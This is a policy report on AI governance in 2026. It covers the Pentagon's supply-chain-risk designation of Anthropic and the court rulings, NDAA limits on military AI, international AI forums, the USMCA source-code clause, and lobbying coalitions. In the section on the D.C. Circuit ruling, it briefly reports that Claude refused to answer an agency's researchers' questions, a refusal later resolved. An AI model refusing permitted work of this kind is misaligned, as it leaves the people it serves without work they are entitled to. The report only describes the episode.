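The US government also buys AI models, and as a large buyer it can set conditions for developers without a law aimed at them. These conditions bind only companies that want to sell to it. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made the consequences of refusing them much more severe.

### How a purchaser makes rules

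A purchase usually starts with a solicitation, in which the Defense Department describes what it wants and lists the clauses the contract will contain. Many clauses come from a standard rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, so one change to the rulebook can affect thousands of later contracts. A developer replies with an offer and often its own usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of its model. The two sides then negotiate the differences.

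After the department and a developer sign a contract, the department can end it "for default" if the developer fails to deliver what it promised. The department can also end the contract "for convenience", even if the developer is not at fault, and normally pays for the work already done. A harsher measure is exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an agency can exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as from the agency's own contracts.

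A developer can decline to bid for a Pentagon contract, or withdraw before signing if the Pentagon rejects its usage policy. Once it has signed, it breaches the contract if it refuses a use that the contract allows. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year from the Pentagon and $800 million from other contractors that use its model in Pentagon projects. It loses $200 million if it withdraws and the Pentagon only buys elsewhere, but it could lose the full $1 billion if the Pentagon also excludes it from those contractors' projects.

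### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic was an early military supplier. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in July 2025 it was one of four American AI companies to get Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. In early 2026, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses".

Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. It said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. Improvements in the models could resolve the first objection but not the second.

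Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described the restrictions more broadly. He told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a model they cannot use for their work is a risk to the supply chain. That is a good reason for suppliers not to build weapons with Claude, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using it for tasks that Anthropic allows.

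On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on FASCSA and a separate defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The government normally reserves the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker cites.

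### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the one under § 3252 was "illegal and baseless". She found that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government's position, which the First Amendment protects (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

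On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It accepted that § 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but held that FASCSA doesn't require one. The dissenting judge thought both laws require a bad motive.

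The government cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a planned operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms. Officials feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

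The same reasoning could apply to other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests and can update them. Anthropic made a similar point on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

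Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before making the formal determination, and called this "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

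As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are weak evidence without a count of the rehearing requests the court refused. Meanwhile, the exclusion stands, and a contractor that uses Claude in Pentagon work risks breaching its contract.

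### What other developers accepted

The Pentagon soon signed a contract with OpenAI, and by May 1 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. The full contracts are not public, so their terms are hard to compare with the ones Anthropic refused.

The best evidence concerning xAI is a sworn court declaration in June, in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had supported Maven, the military's main AI software platform. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that this work helped to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in the Iran war. xAI evidently allows its model to support targeting. Anthropic's two exceptions would not necessarily have ruled this out, as long as people chose the targets.

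On June 5, Trump extended the Pentagon's position to national security agencies generally. His memorandum, NSPM-11, orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A developer therefore has little room to negotiate exceptions, regardless of what it accepted in an earlier contract.

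The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires agencies to respect civil liberties and makes commanders accountable for doing so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses this as "lip service". If suppliers can't impose limits, the remaining limits come from the Constitution, existing law and the department's own policies, which Congress can change or add to.

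### What the 2026 defence law requires

Congress had already put nearly two dozen AI provisions into the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. Most of those that limit or supervise AI apply to the department. The table compares the main ones with proposals for fiscal year 2027. It draws on *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) and the Senate bill.

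| Provision | Version | Who must comply | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the autonomous-weapons policy | 2026 law | Department | Report only |
| Set up a committee on advanced AI, which reports by January 31, 2027 | 2026 law | Department | Planning and a report |
| Write a common method for assessing AI models, then assess major systems by January 2028 | 2026 law | Department | Testing |
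| Apply security standards to AI contractors | 2026 law | Suppliers, once the standards are in their contracts | Security |
| Stop using certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's | 2026 law | Department | Sourcing |
| Update the autonomous-weapons policy and identify responsible commanders | House, 2027 | Department | Policy-making |
| Keep human judgment over lethal force; ban AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons; restrict surveillance in the US | Senate, 2027 | Department | Limits on use |
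| Test systems in realistic conditions and keep records of failures | Senate, 2027 | Department | Testing and records |
| Keep government data out of the training of commercial models | Senate, 2027 | Suppliers, through procurement rules | Data security |
| Refuse IT providers that share software vulnerabilities with countries of concern | Senate, 2027 | Department; suppliers that want its business | Sourcing |
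| Set biosecurity requirements for certain AI models | Senate, 2027 | Suppliers, through procurement rules | Safety |

The assessment rule is the part of the 2026 law most similar to the safety frameworks in state frontier laws, but Congress set no minimum performance standard. It also defined major systems as those with at least 500 users a year, excluding those used only for research or testing. A powerful model used by a few dozen intelligence officers could therefore be exempt from the mandatory assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped keep the provision in the final bill.

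The committee on advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own. It has to prepare a policy for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, but needs to meet only once every three months. At the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the department had met the April deadline for setting it up.

The security standards could affect developers more directly. The department has to address threats such as insiders and tampering with training data, and then write the standards into contracts. Congress also told it to weigh the standards' benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Hegseth had favoured speed in a January strategy memo, which stated that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

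### The Senate's limits for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the most detailed limits on military AI in either chamber's bill. They closely follow a proposal that Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. Supporters did not have to win a separate floor vote to add the text because the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

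The Senate bill would put into law the standard in the department's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under the directive, a person can assess the surroundings and launch a weapon that then operates on its own. The bill would add ways to stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and commanders' "ultimate human responsibility". But it would not ban the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic declined to support, and it encourages the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It leaves unclear whether senior officials could still waive reviews in urgent cases, as the directive allows.

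"Human judgment" can mean very little when the military selects targets quickly. It reportedly selected more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Each decision may have taken longer, since several teams can review targets at once, but the Senate text sets no minimum review time.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's separate AI Guardrails Act would set a clearer standard by requiring evidence that a system used in applying force makes no more errors than trained people do. Maven would have failed that standard in early tests, when, Just Security reports, it identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The Senate committee instead wants the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work "as anticipated" against adversaries who adapt. The administration has proposed cutting that office's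 budget by two-thirds.

The Senate text's nuclear provision is stricter. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would prohibit. Congress had already declared it US policy in the 2025 defence law that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*.

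The Senate text would bar the department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers the text's protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The surveillance provision covers much of what Anthropic had asked for, but it would bind the department whichever company supplied the model.

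The House committee's version would give the department a year to update its autonomous-weapons policy, though NSPM-11 had already ordered an update within 90 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticised the House draft for not strengthening human oversight. If negotiators leave the Senate's limits out of the final bill, Reed will have another chance to pass them, because he is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

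### Limits in law or room to decide

In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which called for the final bill to include "robust guardrails" to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. A statute would last longer than a supplier's terms or a department directive, because neither the department nor the defence secretary can repeal a law, whereas the department can replace a supplier whose terms it dislikes and the secretary can rewrite a directive.

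The Pentagon's case for flexibility is about speed and who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth warns in his memo that slow adoption is itself a danger, and Michael objects to suppliers restricting military work. The democratic argument that a private company should not decide how a country fights is sound, but it counts against limits set by developers, not those set by Congress.

A better objection to a statute is that it may become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. They also suggest letting the department deviate from parts of the policy when it has good reason. One risk of expiry is that limits would disappear if Congress failed to agree on new ones.

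In an October *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed giving the government broad default rights to technical data and software. It also opposed limits on contractors' share buybacks, saying such limits would discourage companies from entering the defence market. The Pentagon and its suppliers can both favour fewer rules and still disagree about a usage policy, because companies want to keep control of products that the Pentagon wants to use freely.

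### What AI laws leave out

The main AI-specific laws in Europe largely do not cover military AI. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. National security remains the responsibility of the member states under the EU's treaties. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

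The EU exemption is narrower for a general-purpose model. If a European army bought a model that the developer also sold to the public, the developer would still have duties under the AI Act, such as documenting the model and managing any systemic risk. The Act would not cover the army's use of a purely military system built on that model. The US Senate's text would mainly regulate that kind of use, but only by the Defense Department. It would not stop another federal agency from using the same model for surveillance.

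## International AI forums and trade agreements

Governments discuss frontier models at AI forums, such as the summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, but most of what they agree there is not legally binding. Trade agreements are binding, and although few mention frontier models, some limit what a regulator can require a software company to hand over.

Governments also bargain differently in the two kinds of venue. A summit's host circulates a declaration, and a government that dislikes it can refuse to sign with little consequence. Trade negotiators can offer something in return for a commitment. In 2025, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and the US cut its tariff on Korean goods from 25 to 15 percent. SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토* reports that the two governments' joint fact sheet that November also included a promise that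 Korea's digital laws would not discriminate against American companies.

### What the AI forums ask of developers

| Forum | Who joined | What it asks of frontier developers | Who refused or stayed out | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Openness about how they measure and reduce risks | Most other countries, which the UK did not invite | None |
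| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 developers at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; hold back models that are too risky | Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others | Public criticism |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | No specific duties | The US and the UK | None |
| New Delhi declaration and company pledges, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US; several developers | Share data on how people use AI; test models in more languages | Developers could choose whether to join | None |
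| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7 governments; companies that volunteer | Eleven actions, including testing, security and incident reporting | Companies that do not volunteer | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The US, the UK and the EU, among other signatories | Whatever each government imposes to carry out the treaty | China, among others | Governments review one another |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, created in August 2025 | All UN members can take part in the dialogue | Nothing directly | The US voted against appointing the panel | None |

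The Seoul commitments come closest to a limit on frontier models. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But the companies set these levels themselves, and no international body checks whether they comply.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement dealt too little with national security and global governance. The New Delhi declaration was easier for the US to accept because it was mostly about spreading AI's benefits and relied on voluntary cooperation.

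The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, tried to make it easier to compare how companies follow its code. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire on the subject. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all pledged to take part. Readers can compare the answers, but a company can stop reporting without a penalty.

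The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only treaty on this list. It takes effect after five governments ratify it, including at least three Council members. Governments that ratify it must then ensure that AI systems used by public bodies respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they can apply the treaty's rules or address the risks in another way, so a frontier developer's duties would depend on national law. The treaty does not set up a court or provide for fines.

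The UN's panel of forty scientists is supposed to summarise the evidence on AI every year without recommending policies. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. By contrast, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, calls for a central UN role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed any global regulation that might constrain AI.

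### The US–China dialogue

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so an agreement between the two governments could matter more than a declaration with eighty signatures. They first tried to reach one in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials went to Switzerland to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation considered the subject almost theoretical and wanted to talk about export controls. Later that year, both governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

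The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that May to start an AI dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

In September the US and China agreed on a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, alongside talks on the technology's risks and benefits, which the US calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) sets out the trade terms in the same package, including recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The White House gave no start date for the AI channel and did not define which incidents it would cover or what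 information the governments would share.

A warning system also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make large developers report serious incidents to it, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The FRONTIER Act would require this reporting under US federal law, but Congress has not passed it.

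Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this statement and the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi called more generally for keeping AI under human control. Bessent's description is therefore weak evidence that the leaders made a specific commitment.

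Holding AI talks alongside trade talks gives the US and Chinese leaders more occasions to meet, but it exposes the AI talks to other disputes. The trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the two governments still disagree about chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP, in a report carried by TAG24, that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Separate meetings would also take away China's best chance to ask for looser export controls in return for cooperation on safety.

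### The source-code clause

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write for a computer. Software companies worry that a foreign government will demand their code and leak it to a local competitor, so they have asked trade negotiators to ban such demands.

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada), in force since July 2020, has one of the broadest bans on requiring access to source code. Under Article 19.16, published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, a member government may not "require the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by someone from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code".

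The treaty defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". This definition could include the procedure a developer uses to train a model or filter its answers, if the source code contains that procedure.

Suppose Canada passed a law requiring developers to deposit a frontier model's code with a regulator before selling the model, and to let accredited private auditors inspect the code every year. For OpenAI, the law would make access to an American company's code a condition of sale, so the US government could complain that Canada had broken the treaty. The same requirement would not cause this problem for Cohere, which is based in Toronto, because the clause protects only software from another member country.

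Canada would probably rely on the exception in the article's second paragraph, which lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A regulator would have a strong case for inspecting OpenAI's code after a serious incident, but a weaker one for making every developer deposit code before a sale, since the deposit would not be for a specific inspection.

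Annual inspections of each model are harder to judge. Canada could argue that regulators in many industries carry out routine inspections, and that an inspection of one named model is specific enough. The developer could reply that the word "specific" would mean little if a regulator could inspect everybody on a schedule. Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, reads the exception narrowly in its comments on the treaty's review. It says that a regulator could act only after documented harm, and might be unable to justify an investigation without seeing the code first.

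The exception does not require harm, and it covers inspections and examinations as well as investigations. Public Citizen's second objection is stronger, because a regulator that must explain why it needs a particular model's code may not know what to look for. The group also warns that the clause limits outside audits. The exception gives the regulatory body access to a company's code, so a private auditor would have to work on the regulator's behalf or do without compulsory access.

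Most existing frontier laws would raise few problems under Article 19.16 of the USMCA. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks and incident reports, which a company can write without disclosing code. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request a general-purpose model's source code when it evaluates that model. The EU is outside the USMCA, but if Canada copied this power, it would have a good argument under the article's exception, because the power applies to evaluations of particular models.

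The treaty also has general exceptions for measures needed to protect public morals or human life and health, and a separate one for measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. The digital trade chapter does not apply to government purchases, so a defence ministry can demand code in a contract.

A developer has to persuade its own government to bring a case under Article 19.16, because it cannot bring one itself. If talks between the governments fail, a panel hears the dispute. If the losing government does not comply, the winner can withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value. For example, if Canada's hypothetical law cost American developers $50 million a year, the US could impose tariffs that cost Canadian exporters about the same amount.

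The clause could also affect state AI laws. If California demanded code from Cohere, Canada could complain to Washington. Under the American law that implements the treaty, only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for violating the treaty. The clause would therefore give a president who disliked the state law another ground for suing, but only as far as the law affected Canadian or Mexican software.

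### Model weights and training data

A frontier model's source code may reveal less than its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Someone with the weights and a small amount of code can run the model. Article 19.16 does not mention weights, which developers normally store in files separate from the source code.

The clause protects an algorithm only if it is "expressed in" source code, and programmers do not write a model's weights. On the ordinary meaning of those words, a regulator could probably demand the weights without breaching the clause. A developer could argue that the weights are part of an algorithm because they determine the steps by which a model turns a question into an answer. No panel has settled the question. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from an association of trade-compliance professionals, lists an AI side letter on source code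 and model weights as a possible change to the treaty. Negotiators would have less need for a side letter if the present text clearly covered both.

The clause is less likely to cover training data. A rule requiring a developer to publish a summary of its training data, as the AI Act does, involves neither code nor an algorithm. A demand for the full dataset might still cause disputes over trade secrets or copyright, which other parts of the treaty cover.

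### The WTO text and the new American deals

For several years the United States also used the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which about ninety members had joined, to seek a ban on governments requiring access to companies' source code. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for that ban and for proposals to protect data flows and stop governments from requiring companies to store data locally. It said Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The text that negotiators published in July 2024 had no source-code clause, but the United States still declined to endorse it. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rules requires every member's consent, and India was among those that objected.

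The second Trump administration went back to seeking protection for software companies, mostly one country at a time. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026) has a table comparing the digital terms of several of the administration's deals by subject, including source-code disclosure.

| Text | Forced disclosure | Other digital terms | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA, 2020 | Ban on demanding source code and algorithms, with an exception for regulators | Protection for data flows; no duty to use local computing facilities | Panel, then equivalent trade retaliation |
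| WTO e-commerce text, 2024 | None | No customs duties on electronic transmissions; rules on electronic signatures and spam | WTO dispute settlement, if members adopt the text |
| US–Malaysia agreement, October 2025 | Malaysia may not compel US companies to transfer proprietary knowledge | No discriminatory digital taxes; consultation before some digital trade deals | Mainly the threat of higher US tariffs |
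| US–Korea fact sheet, November 2025 | None specific to source code | Fair treatment of US companies in digital laws; easier data transfers | Mainly the threat of higher US tariffs |
| US–EU deal, 2025 | None | No fees on technology companies for using telecom networks | Mainly the threat of higher US tariffs |

The Malaysian term on forced transfers comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including technology transfer requirements* (2025). "Proprietary knowledge" is a wider phrase than "source code", and a developer could plausibly argue that it covers unpublished model weights. It may also be easier to apply to secret training methods. A safety regulator's request might still not count as a forced transfer, because the regulator might only want to look at the weights.

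Malaysian ministers have played down the country's obligations under its agreement with the United States. Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential US interests. "It is just consultation", the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, told reporters, according to Malay Mail (2025). He was right that a duty to consult does not require American approval. In Newswav's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty*, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, goes further and calls the agreement non-binding. That is difficult to reconcile with a signed agreement that sets out what Malaysia "shall" do, although the US would probably respond to a breach by raising tariffs before it turned to a court.

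### Tariff threats against digital rules

The United States can also press governments that have made no commitments about their digital rules. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade negotiator, can investigate a foreign practice. If the USTR finds that the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and harms American commerce, it can impose tariffs without a vote in Congress or a ruling from an international panel.

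The Trump administration has aimed most of its threats at taxes on digital services and at two EU laws on large platforms. The Digital Markets Act limits how the biggest platforms treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act covers illegal content and other online risks. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries that planned new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, American lawmakers asked him to investigate both laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

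That month the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). On July 24 Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

Four months later the formal investigation had apparently not begun. SBS cites a Politico report of November 22 that the USTR was preparing to investigate digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia. On November 28 the Townhall opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging the president to open the European case, partly because he could do so without the support of the new Democratic majorities.

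A separate case already gives the administration some leverage. On November 25 the USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15 percent on EU goods over excess manufacturing capacity. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) notes that the rate could rise to 20 percent if the US is dissatisfied with consultations or with the EU's existing commitments. Those five extra percentage points would cost €5 billion on €100 billion of goods, more than five times Google's fine. Although the proposal concerns manufacturing, European officials may connect it to digital rules if the US complains about them at the same time.

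US threats have worked better against taxes than against regulation. In June 2025 Canada said it would repeal its digital services tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, but the UK kept its tax when it made a deal with the US that year. The EU promised not to introduce network fees but refused to give up its platform laws and has continued to fine companies under them. The promise on fees may not last. According to Townhall, a committee of the European Parliament took up amendments in November 2026 that would let telecom companies charge them.

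Recent US complaints are mostly about online platforms, competition and taxes rather than the AI Act, although the US Mission opposed the EU's code of practice in a 2025 letter. A government that wants to avoid a tariff could still decide to treat frontier developers leniently, because the same companies often own the platforms.

### The USMCA review

The USMCA requires its three members to decide after six years whether to extend it for another sixteen. On July 1, 2026, Canada and Mexico wanted an extension and the United States refused. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) explains that the agreement remains in force until 2036 unless a member gives six months' notice and leaves. Article 19.16 therefore still applies. The three governments must now review the agreement every year, and the US can ask for changes to the digital chapter as a condition of renewal.

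The United States has complained mainly about Canadian rules for streaming and online news. Opportimes' *Obstacles in the USMCA review* reports that Canada's digital measures were among the problems the USTR wanted to resolve before renewing the agreement. *Managing Tariff Risk As USMCA Enters Annual Review* (Schwesig and Scharf, 2026) says the USTR opened a public consultation on October 2 for the 2027 review. ICPA had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal for the digital chapter in published government documents, so the AI side letter remains speculative.

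Public Citizen wants the opposite change because it fears that companies will keep using trade rules to block domestic regulation. In the current review, however, the Trump administration has more control over the terms than consumer groups do.

### Binding rules for companies, promises for the public

Public Citizen argues that large technology companies used their influence over American trade policy to restrict future regulation before legislatures could act. The source-code clause partly fits this account, because the three USMCA governments accepted it before most of their legislators had considered frontier AI, and a later law cannot change their treaty obligations to one another. People harmed by a frontier model have no comparable way to enforce the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul commitments.

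Although the clause is binding, it gives companies limited protection. It has exceptions for regulators and for security, it is doubtful that it covers model weights, and only governments can invoke it. No government has yet brought a dispute under it over AI regulation. The 2023 US reversal at the WTO left the USMCA clause in place, but it showed that companies cannot count on the US government to defend their position.

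The clause may have had an effect even though no disputes have been brought under it. Officials may drop a proposal when a trade lawyer warns them about it, and researchers would have trouble finding a rule that was never published. To measure the effect, researchers would need internal drafts or interviews with officials, and evidence that the officials would have gone ahead without the warning.

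Some international commitments to protect the public are also legally binding. The Council of Europe convention is a treaty, and the USMCA requires its members to have laws on consumer protection and personal data. More important for frontier developers, legislators can make voluntary promises mandatory in domestic law. Companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to do so, whether or not they made that promise.

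## Coalitions and policy networks across venues

Anthropic and OpenAI both made the voluntary safety commitments at Seoul and later signed the EU's code of practice. But in June 2026, groups linked to the two companies spent money on opposite sides of a Democratic primary in New York. Public First, a network of political groups that Anthropic helps fund, spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $8 million to defeat him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

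Many actors in AI policy are allies in one venue and opponents in another, so classifying them as for or against regulation is of limited use.

### Where ten actors stand

The table gives each actor's position on four disputes, based on public statements where they exist and otherwise on conduct, such as signing the code. "Amend" means the actor accepted a rule but wanted different terms, and "absent" means it played no prominent public part. Members of the broader groups do not always agree, so those rows describe the most visible members.

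| Actor | Ban on state AI laws | Frontier-AI statutes | Chip controls on China | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Oppose | Amend SB 1047; support SB 53 | Support | Support (signed the code) |
| OpenAI | Support federal rules in place of state ones | Oppose SB 1047; amend SB 53 | Amend | Amend the Act; signed the code |
| Meta | Support | Oppose SB 1047 | No clear position | Oppose the code |
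| Nvidia | Support | Absent | Oppose | Absent |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Support | Oppose | No clear position | Absent |
| Mistral | Absent | Absent | Absent | Amend the Act; signed the code |
| State attorneys general | Most oppose | Absent as a group, though some enforce the laws | Absent | Absent |
| Child-safety groups | Oppose | Mostly absent | Absent | Amend (stronger code) |
| Creators' organisations | Oppose | Some supported SB 1047 | Absent | Amend (stronger copyright duties) |
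| AI safety groups | Oppose | Support, with amendments | Support | Amend (stronger code) |

Some of these positions are conditional. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ten-year ban in June 2025, but the company would accept a federal standard that it thought strong enough. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, which it said "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI.

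Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, acts partly through the group Leading the Future. The group has attacked the RAISE Act as an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" (quoted in Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has urged Congress to adopt the White House's framework for overriding state laws, according to Common Dreams (*Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money*).

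### Why allies in one venue are opponents in another

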